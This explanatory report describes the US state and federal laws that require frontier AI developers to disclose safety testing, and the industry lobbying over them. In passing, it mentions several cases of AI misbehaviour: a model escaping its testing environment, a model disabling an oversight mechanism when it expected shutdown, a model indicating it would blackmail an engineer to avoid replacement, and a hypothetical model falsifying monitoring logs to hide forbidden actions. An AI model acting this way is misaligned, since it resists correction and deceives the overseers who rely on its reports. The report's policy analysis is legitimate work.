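# How AI companies have fought laws that require them to disclose safety testing

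## The laws in dispute and the groups that fought over them

Since 2024, state legislatures and Congress have considered laws that would require developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models to publish how they test those models for severe dangers, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws. Some technology companies, investors and industry associations tried to stop the bills, some negotiated over the wording, and some asked Congress for a single national law instead, though the same organisation sometimes did more than one of these. The laws concern a small number of firms. They apply to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and place their strictest requirements on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

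### Safety evaluations, and what companies published by choice

A safety evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous or whether its safeguards hold. To find out whether a model can break into a computer network, testers might build a copy of a company's network, seal it off from the internet, give the model hacking tools and the goal of reaching a protected file, and count how many attempts in a hundred succeed. To check the safeguards, they might put the same request to the version meant for customers, then reword it, disguise it as homework or split it into innocent-looking pieces, and record how often the model complies. The results are only partial evidence, because a model that fails may succeed with better tools or more attempts, and a score from a mock network may not carry over to a real one.

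The tests can also go wrong. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026), which announced a federal disclosure bill, quotes Representative Erin Houchin as saying that one of the country's most advanced systems had that week broken out of its developer's testing environment and reached systems "it was never supposed to touch". She cited the incident to argue that the public should hear about such events.

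Several developers published safety plans and system cards before any law required them to. A safety plan set out the dangers the company would test for and what it would do if it found them. A system card came out with a new model and described it, usually with some test results. The companies decided what went into both. Several had also made public promises about safety plans and red teaming (having people attack a model to find its weaknesses), first under President Biden and then at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the state's bill, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that he largely wanted to write those promises into law because the companies' behaviour had not matched them. "We're holding them to even less than what they promised," he said. IAPP reported no examples from him of companies falling short of their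 promises.

The laws still rely heavily on the companies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that because developers hold much of the technical expertise, California's law lets them design their own risk management, requires them to disclose the evidence for it, and gives public bodies the power to check it.

### Two years of bills

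| Date | Where | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2024 | California | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| 12 June 2025 | New York | The legislature passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act |
| 29 September 2025 | California | Newsom signs SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 |
| 19 December 2025 | New York | Governor Kathy Hochul signs the RAISE Act, with amendments to follow |
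| 27 March 2026 | New York | Hochul signs the amendments; the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| 6 July 2026 | Illinois | Governor JB Pritzker signs SB 315 |
| 23 July 2026 | Congress | Six House members introduce the FRONTIER Act |

California Senate Bill (SB) 1047 would have made companies run safety tests on models that cost more than $100 million to train. Brice (2024), in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, reported that the prospect of the bill passing led the technology industry to lobby intensely, partly because the bill would in practice have set a national standard. Exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes the new law as a pared-down successor to SB 1047, without some of its most criticized provisions.

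Illinois was the third state to pass such a law, and it added a yearly independent audit. Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that the whole law takes effect on 1 January 2028, while the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes two stages, with most provisions taking effect a year earlier. The law firm's account is more detailed and probably correct. It is also consistent with Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), which says the audits start in 2028.

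### Where lobbyists can act

Lobbying means trying to persuade legislators or officials to decide a matter in a particular way, through meetings, testimony, letters and suggested wording. Companies lobby through their own staff, hired firms and trade groups, which are associations that companies pay to speak for an industry. Because a company can oppose a bill through a trade group without signing anything in its own name, its silence on a bill is weak evidence that it had no view.

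In California, a bill must pass committees and a full vote in both the Senate and the Assembly. If the second chamber changes the text, the first must vote on it again. The governor can then sign or veto the bill but cannot rewrite it, so anyone who wants different wording must get it changed before the legislature's final vote. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025), the Senate passed SB 53 in May 2025, when it was largely a whistleblower protection bill. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, added the disclosure duties that summer, when the bill was already in the Assembly. He called the new text a working draft and invited feedback from anyone.

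A governor's veto power can also shape a bill long before the governor uses it, since a sponsor who has lost one bill has good reason to write the next with the governor in mind. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models. One of its three leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had lobbied against the bill. MultiState nonetheless found the group's principles surprisingly close to those of SB 1047, and Wiener drew on the group's report when he rewrote the bill.

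New York leaves much more room to change a bill after it passes. Both chambers passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, the Senate almost unanimously. But the governor's time to decide (ten days, excluding Sundays, according to IAPP) starts only when the legislature delivers the bill, and Hochul did not receive it until December (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). She could then ask for chapter amendments, which the governor and legislature agree on as a condition of her signature and enact afterwards.

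Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Hochul used that power to first propose replacing the whole text with the exact wording of California's weaker law, and that legislators then negotiated some stronger measures back in. Her stated reason was that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to her signing memorandum, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes. The procedure gave opponents who had lost both floor votes in June about six more months to lobby a single official, the governor.

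### The companies, trade groups, advocates and sponsors

Four developers appear throughout the dispute. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google makes Gemini. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has a particular stake in rules about what users might later do with a model because it has released many of its models for anyone to download and modify. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI companies, helps fund Leading the Future, a political committee that spends on elections.

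Several trade groups lobbied on state AI bills:

- The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) represents technology companies in Washington and also opposes bills in state capitals.
- NetChoice is best known for suing states over laws on social media and online speech.
- Chamber of Progress presents itself as a centre-left voice for the technology industry.
- The American Innovators Network, which started in 2025 with backing from Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator, speaks for smaller companies.

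Encode, an advocacy group that began as a youth movement, supported the bills in California and New York. Its vice president of public policy, Adam Billen, told IAPP that the RAISE Act would keep policymakers from repeating their failure to legislate on social media. The Midas Project is a small non-profit that monitors whether AI companies keep their public commitments. OpenAI later subpoenaed both groups.

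Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 and SB 53. Alex Bores, a Democrat, sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly and then ran for Congress. He lost his primary in June 2026, after Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*.

### Opposing a bill, changing it, or asking Congress instead

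News coverage tends to present the industry's different positions as one, as in the title of Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025). "Opposed" can cover at least three different requests, which would leave the public with very different amounts of information about safety testing.

Some groups oppose a bill outright, as CCIA did with SB 5, a broad AI law in Connecticut. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that CCIA opposed the bill at a committee hearing in March 2026 and asked the governor to veto it in May. He signed it. The AI Alliance, an association whose members include Meta, IBM and Oracle, attacked the whole design of the RAISE Act in a letter to New York's legislative leaders. It argued that developers cannot foresee every harmful use of their products, and that the required safety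 protocol would add busy work and distract from existing efforts to manage risk.

A group may instead want to amend a bill. In Illinois, the trade group TechNet objected to the audit requirement, which it said would have private auditors make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards to guide them. A group can hold that view and still support disclosure. But an amendment can do anything from tidying a definition to removing a bill's main duty. Supporters ask for amendments too. OpenAI and Anthropic both took part in the negotiations over the Illinois bill and supported it.

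The remaining request is for a federal law to replace state ones, which depends on preemption, where federal law overrides state law. Congress can set a minimum standard and let states keep stricter laws, or set a maximum that overrides those stricter laws. It can also block state rules without replacing them. A proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws would have done roughly that, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove it from a budget bill.

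The FRONTIER Act differs in that it contains disclosure, audit and incident-reporting duties of its own. As introduced, it would also have stopped states from going beyond its requirements. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Representative Lori Trahan, 2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind of statute the bill's preemption clause was aimed at. In November 2026 Trahan, the bill's leading Democrat, released an outline of revisions that would let states go further. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not signed on to the changes by the start of December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). "We would prefer a federal law" is therefore an incomplete position until the speaker says what the law would require and whether states could go beyond it. Matt Schruers, CCIA's chief executive, gave one version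 of this position at a panel that month. He said, "Preemption for its own sake is not really an objective," and that he wanted a harmonised national approach, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

Companies disagree about these laws, and some have changed their positions. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, arguing that frontier safety should be left to the federal government. In April 2026, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told an Illinois Senate committee that the federal government was still well placed to lead, but that Illinois, California and New York could lead too if their frameworks matched. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, called this approach "reverse federalism", in which aligned state laws set a national standard before Congress acts.

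It is hard to say how much of that is a change of mind. The bills changed as well, and it is easier to support a law after helping to shape it. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and would have tied penalties to the cost of computing power, whereas the Illinois law caps penalties at $3 million. But SB 1047 would also have required annual independent audits, which California dropped from SB 53 and Illinois put back. OpenAI therefore backed a bill in 2026 with at least one substantial duty from the bill it fought in 2024, though supporting a bill does not mean endorsing every clause.

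The agreement in Illinois did not extend to elections. Anthropic, which sent representatives to the Illinois signing, has supplied half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action, a political group that backs candidates who favour more government oversight of AI, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has personally donated to Leading the Future, the committee that spent against Bores.

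## What the laws require developers to disclose

The three state laws share most of their wording. New York's amended RAISE Act repeats long passages of California's SB 53, and Illinois modelled its law on the other two, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). SB 53 requires developers to publish some information about safety testing and to send other information to state officials, in reports that the public has no right to see.

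### Which developers SB 53 covers

California's *SB 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning any person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. The threshold for a frontier model is 10^26 computing operations, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a company cannot stay under it by dividing the work into stages.

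A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, whether or not the money came from AI. A small laboratory that belongs to a big company therefore qualifies, but an independent start-up that has spent billions of its investors' dollars on training does not qualify until the year after its revenue passes the threshold.

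Smaller frontier developers must publish a short report with each model, report serious incidents, avoid false statements about catastrophic risk and follow the law's whistleblower rules. Only large ones must publish a safety framework and summarise their risk assessments. From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature each year on whether the law's definitions of these developers still fit the industry, but it cannot change the definitions itself.

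### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Most of the duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk", and the definition is narrow. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes from a single incident: death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

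- giving expert-level help to someone who is creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or doing something else without oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

This definition excludes a hiring tool that discriminates against thousands of applicants and a chatbot that encourages one teenager to self-harm. It may also exclude some large cyberattacks. If a criminal uses a model to write attack code but directs each step himself, the attack has had human oversight, and no item on the list clearly applies. The federal FRONTIER Act would cover this case by adding cyber weapons to the list of weapons.

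SB 53 also excludes risks from information that anyone could find in substantially similar form outside a foundation model. A developer whose model recites a textbook passage on toxins can therefore disregard that result. In practice, comparing the model's output with existing sources is an important part of any test for weapons risk, and the developer decides how to make the comparison.

### The safety framework

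A large frontier developer must write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website, put it into practice and comply with it. The framework has to describe how the company approaches ten subjects:

- the use of national standards, international standards and industry best practice;
- the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it assesses models against them;
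- the safeguards it applies in light of those assessments;
- its review of the assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house;
- the use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- when it will update the framework, and how it decides that a modified model needs a new public report;
- cybersecurity for unreleased model weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that someone would need to copy in order to run it;
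- how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
- the internal governance that makes sure staff carry all this out;
- the risks from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets round human oversight.

The legislature let each company decide what its answers would say. For example, a developer might write that it will test whether every model can help people make nerve agents, and hold back any model that helps a novice beyond a limit the developer has chosen. It must then do both, because the law penalizes developers that don't comply with their own frameworks. This is the main legal change from the voluntary safety plans that companies published before.

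The company can still change its framework. It must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. SB 53 does not require it to publish before the change takes effect. A developer could therefore loosen a threshold, release a model that would have failed the old one, and explain the change a few weeks later. The explanation would be public and could not be materially misleading, but SB 53 sets no standard for an adequate justification.

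### The report that comes with each model

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The basic report contains little information about safety. It lists the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

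Large frontier developers must also summarize the catastrophic risk assessments they carried out under their framework, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and any other steps they took to follow the framework for that model. They can put all of it in a system card.

Readers learn only as much as the company chooses to summarise. SB 53 does not require companies to disclose the number of attempts in each test, the tools that testers gave the model, or raw scores. The clause on third-party evaluators does not require a company to hire any, so a company that used none could apparently comply by disclosing that fact. This duty is weak, but large developers can no longer leave out the subject of third-party evaluation.

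Developers must publish the transparency report before or at the same time as they release the model, so outside researchers may first see the test results on the day that customers get the model. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, but excludes giving it to outsiders mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it. Using a model inside the company does not count either, so a model used only internally does not need a transparency report.

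### Confidential summaries of internal risk

SB 53 separately requires large frontier developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's disaster response, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and gives the office in writing.

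A company might use a new model to write code or run experiments for months before customers get it. During that time, the model could have access to the company's systems, including those that monitor it. The confidential summaries give the state some view of this period, but they cover only assessments the company has made, and the clause sets no minimum number. The summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act, which normally lets people request government documents, and the office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know.

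### Critical safety incidents

The same office receives reports of critical safety incidents. The California Legislature put four events on the list:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
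- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The ordinary report includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The developer can amend the report later, and members of the public can also submit reports.

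The injury conditions exclude events that many people would expect the list to cover. If a foreign intelligence service stole a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft under the item on model weights. A model's escape from a testing environment would be reportable as a loss of control only if it caused death or bodily injury. The escape could still qualify if the model had deceived its developer and the risk of catastrophe had materially increased, but the developer would make that judgment first. The FRONTIER Act would drop the injury condition for theft and loss of control.

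From 1 January 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about incidents. It can also pass individual reports to them, federal authorities or other state agencies, but these reports are exempt from public records requests. Californians could therefore learn how many incidents the state had reviewed in a year without learning which companies had them.

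### Whistleblowers, redactions and false statements

Because so much depends on what a company chooses to report, SB 53 also protects some of the employees who would know if a report was wrong, namely those whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish these employees for reporting a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor or a colleague with power to investigate. It also may not use a contract to prevent such reports. These protections do not extend to reports made to journalists. California's general whistleblower law still applies to everyone else at the company.

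Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must update the person who made the report monthly on the investigation and share reports with the company's officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding anyone the report accuses. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

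Companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. SB 53 does not assign any official to check the redactions or require companies to send the state an unredacted copy.

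It is a separate violation for a frontier developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. Both bans also cover statements outside the documents that the act requires, so a company could violate them in a blog post or an interview. Statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time are exempt.

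### Enforcement, and what SB 53 leaves to the companies

Under SB 53, only the state attorney general can seek a civil penalty, and only against a large frontier developer. Section 22757.15 of the enacted text caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, with the amount depending on severity, though some published summaries give the maximum as $10 million. A developer can be penalized for a missing or deficient document, a false statement, an unreported incident, or a failure to follow its own framework. Smaller frontier developers also have duties under the law but face no civil penalty under this section.

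SB 53 does not require any particular safety test, set a minimum result, or make companies get approval before they release a model. A large developer could find that its model gives substantial help with a biological weapon, publish an accurate summary of that result, and release the model the same day without breaking the transparency rules. The release would break the law if the company's own framework had committed the developer to act differently. Other laws might still apply, but SB 53 gives the state no power to stop the release.

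### How New York, Illinois and the federal bill differ

The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which contains the amended RAISE Act, uses California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. Its requirements for frameworks and transparency reports are nearly identical to California's, though Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* calls them identical. The ten subjects are the same, but New York requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, while California requires a description of how it "approaches" them. New York's wording gives officials a slightly stronger basis for requesting a fuller framework.

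The larger differences concern the state's own role. New York places a new office inside its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. A developer must report a critical safety incident to that office within 72 hours. The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Without the second trigger, a company could delay the deadline by prolonging an internal investigation.

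The New York office can also write rules, and it may consider requiring more information than the act does, including details of what happened after an incident. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power to add disclosure duties. Any alternative to the three-month schedule for internal-use summaries also needs the New York office's agreement.

Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and renew it at least every two years. The statement identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts. It contains nothing about safety tests, so it is more like a business registration than a licence. The companies share the cost of running the office. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions of its own, and it expressly rules out private lawsuits over violations.

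Illinois also requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit whether they have complied with their frameworks. According to Wilson Sonsini, this requirement applies from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes it as a move away from relying solely on documents that developers write about themselves. The auditor must be independent and suitably experienced, with access to all necessary materials, but must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules, according to DLA Piper (2026). The company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted version of the report, according to a guide from Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the company must keep the audit report for as long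 as the model exists and for five years afterwards.

An auditor who checks whether a company follows its own framework does not necessarily judge whether the framework is any good. A company with a vague plan may pass more easily than one with a demanding plan, which might give companies a reason to promise less.

Illinois requires developers to report incidents to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general within 72 hours. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law's definitions and thresholds closely follow those of California and New York, but it adds stronger duties on internal whistleblower reporting. It is somewhat unclear when transparency reports become mandatory. *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), which the law firm McDermott wrote before the governor signed the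 bill, says the requirement starts in 2028, along with the audits, although the law as a whole takes effect in 2027.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would cover more companies than the state laws in one respect and subject the biggest ones to much closer scrutiny. It defines a large developer as one with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous 36 months. This would include a heavily funded start-up with modest sales, which the state laws treat as small. Large developers would have to publish a framework and transparency reports, commission a yearly compliance audit similar to the one in Illinois, and send the Department of Commerce an unredacted copy of any publication they redact. But the bill's ban on false statements is narrower than California's, since it covers only those a company knowingly makes in a transparency report.

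Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body with a federal licence to assess AI risks. This requirement would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the company's framework and safeguards are adequate, and it would recommend corrections. The bill defines adequacy as a model's expected benefits outweighing its catastrophic risk. Judging that is much harder than checking whether a company followed its own plan, and the bill leaves most of the method to the verifiers and to federal rules.

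Besides requiring disclosure, the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million a day for violating an order. Its original text would also override state rules on these subjects. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the bill went to two House committees on the day it was introduced.

The table below sets the three state laws beside the federal bill as introduced.

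| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for most duties | Not yet law |
| Size test for main duties | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Same | Same | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over 36 months |
| Public framework | Yes | Yes, "in detail" | Yes | Yes, with minimum contents in federal rules |
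| Risk summaries at release | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internal-use risk summaries | Every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts | Regularly | Every three months, or on a schedule the department accepts |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline for imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
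| Outside audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 | Yearly, plus reports from a licensed verifier for very large developers |
| Registration | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Own whistleblower provisions | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty for a disclosure violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million for each day |

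All three states also try to avoid duplicating future federal rules. California and New York let their offices accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of the state's own if it is at least as strict. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes a broader provision in Illinois, where equivalent federal rules could also substitute for the state's requirements on risk mitigation and audits.

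### The European comparison

The European Union is stricter than any of the three states in most respects. Its AI Act places binding duties on general-purpose models with systemic risk, and it presumes such risk above 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Companies can voluntarily sign the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show how they meet those duties. Signatories agree to decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and to proceed with a model only if it stays within that limit. They also agree to use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions, and to give the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each model around the time of release. They must submit a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach, which can include the theft of model weights, within five days, even if nobody is injured. The Commission can fine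 a company that breaches the act up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the code is mainly a way to inform the regulator. Signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so the American state laws are stricter about publication.

### A worked example

Suppose a company had $2 billion in revenue in 2027. On 1 March 2028, when all three state laws are fully in force, it releases a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and offers it in California, New York and Illinois. The company is above both the revenue and compute thresholds, so it is a large frontier developer in each state.

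By the day of release, the company must have a framework on its website and must publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments, their results and any role for outside evaluators. One system card can probably serve all three states because they require such similar contents. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* confirms that Illinois also accepts a system card. The company also needs current disclosure statements in New York and Illinois. If it has assessed the risks of using the model in-house, it must send each state a confidential summary on that state's schedule. In Illinois, it must also arrange its yearly audit.

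On the morning of 22 March, three weeks after release, the company's engineers find a serious fault. The kind of fault determines what happens next.

Suppose a company discovers that an unusual way of phrasing requests gets past its model's safeguards, and that the model then gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. The company finds no sign that anyone has used the trick. Most people would call this serious, but the company would not have to report it to California or New York because it fits none of the four types of incident in their laws: nobody has been hurt, nobody has taken the weights, the company has not lost control of the model, and the model has not deceived the company. The same is probably true in Illinois, because its definitions closely follow theirs.

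The company would still have to withdraw the model if its framework promises to do so in these circumstances. If the repaired model counts as substantially modified, the company must publish a new transparency report when it releases that version. Its executives could not tell customers the next day that the safeguards reliably block such requests. It is less clear whether the company would have to correct the report it published on 1 March, which was accurate as far as anyone knew at the time. California and New York ban misleading statements but do not expressly require developers to update a report when new facts emerge.

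Now suppose the fault is different. While doing routine work inside the company, the model has been altering the logs that staff use to monitor it, in order to hide actions they had forbidden. The company concludes that this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. That is a critical safety incident, and the deadlines are as follows:

| Recipient | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| New York's office in the Department of Financial Services | Morning of 25 March 2028 |
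| Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general | Morning of 25 March 2028 |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | 6 April 2028 |

New York's 72 hours include weekends, and 25 March 2028 is a Saturday. The New York and Illinois deadlines could also fall earlier. If the engineers had seen enough on 20 March to form a reasonable belief that the model was deceiving them, the 72 hours would run from then, even if their managers reached a formal conclusion two days later.

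If the incident also put someone's life in imminent danger, the company would have to alert the police or another suitable authority by the morning of 23 March. The company would be wise to file the ordinary reports as well, since the statutes do not clearly waive them once it has sent the urgent one.

If these were its first violations, missing the deadline in all three states would cost the company at most $3 million, or 0.15% of its annual revenue. None of the incident reports would be public. The yearly reports from California and New York might include the event in an anonymous total. In Illinois, an auditor would also have to check whether the company had followed its framework, which has to cover the response to critical safety incidents. The company would then have to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted report. Readers might learn something from these about what went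 wrong and which company was responsible, depending on how much the company removed.

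## The case for mandatory disclosure

Supporters think the public should have even the limited information these laws produce, because otherwise it must depend on what companies choose to publish. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by Newsom's working group, makes the fullest version of this argument. The report does not endorse any bill, but Senator Scott Wiener drew on it for SB 53, which Encode and two other advocacy groups sponsored. In *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a September 2025 press release from Wiener's office, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell said that AI could cause catastrophes in the near future, and yet "we have fewer legal requirements on these companies than we do on sandwich shops".

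### What only the developers know

Developers can study a frontier model, with or without its safeguards, for months before its release. Outside researchers usually have to wait for the release, and even then the company's terms of service may forbid the tests they want to run. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier research that found companies discourage such work by implicitly threatening to ban researchers who demonstrate safety flaws.

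The paper concludes that developers know the most about what their models can do, and that officials and outside experts need access to that information. Much of its evidence is historical. Tobacco companies hid what they knew about smoking until lawsuits exposed it. In 1968, a report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures, melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil's researchers later predicted global warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83%, while the company publicly treated such projections as uncertain or speculative. The paper suggests that independent risk assessment could have given governments the evidence much earlier.

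These cases show what companies can do with private knowledge, but not that AI developers are doing the same. Several developers have published results that make their products look bad. Bommasani and colleagues themselves cited OpenAI's system card for its o1 model, which reported that the model tried to switch off an oversight mechanism in 5% of tests where it had been led to expect a shutdown. In its analysis of SB 53, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) cited Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, which described an experiment where the model indicated it would blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced.

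When legislators considered making disclosure mandatory, they relied partly on documents that companies had published voluntarily. An opponent could say this proves that the voluntary system works. Supporters can answer that it shows how useful the documents are, and how little legislators would know if companies stopped publishing them.

### Whether voluntary publication can last

Safety tests can delay a release, and a company that publishes a worrying result gives rivals and critics material to use against it. In its endorsement of SB 53, Anthropic (2025) warned that without the law, companies with increasingly powerful models could have growing incentives to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes to compete.

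*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed measurements of what companies publish. It uses 100 indicators, each describing what a company must disclose to satisfy it. Twelve concern how the company acquired its training data. The researchers contacted 23 companies, scored 13, and asked them to submit reports on their own practices. Six did not, including Anthropic and xAI, so the researchers collected public information about them instead. They used AI agents to help with the search and reviewed everything the agents found.

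| Group | Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average score rose from 37 in the first edition in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to just under 41 in 2025.

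This fall supports Anthropic's warning less strongly than it seems to, because the two years are hard to compare. According to the project's home page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers rewrote the indicators in 2025 and made several of them harder to meet. They also added some companies that scored badly. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), a Brazilian magazine article, advises caution about the fall for the same reason. In October 2026, it still treated the 2025 edition as the current one.

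Companies that the researchers had assessed before scored lower, which the addition of new companies cannot explain. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. Harder indicators might account for the small losses, but probably not for all of the large ones. Wan and colleagues also found that some companies had stopped disclosing certain information. AI21 Labs, for instance, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

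The index also covers subjects that have little to do with these laws, such as energy use and payments for data. Its findings on safety tests are more mixed than the headline scores. Companies tended to publish evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks, but often didn't describe the methods in enough detail for others to reproduce them. Only some let outside evaluators test a model before release. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, though a model can do well on a question simply because it has seen it before. The index is therefore better evidence that safety reports lacked detail than that companies failed to publish them.

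Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all belong to an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, landed in the middle of the index's ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little reason to aim for a high one. They did not expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the subjects where it was worst. This agrees with the California report, but the two are not fully independent, since Rishi Bommasani was a lead writer of that report and also worked on the index.

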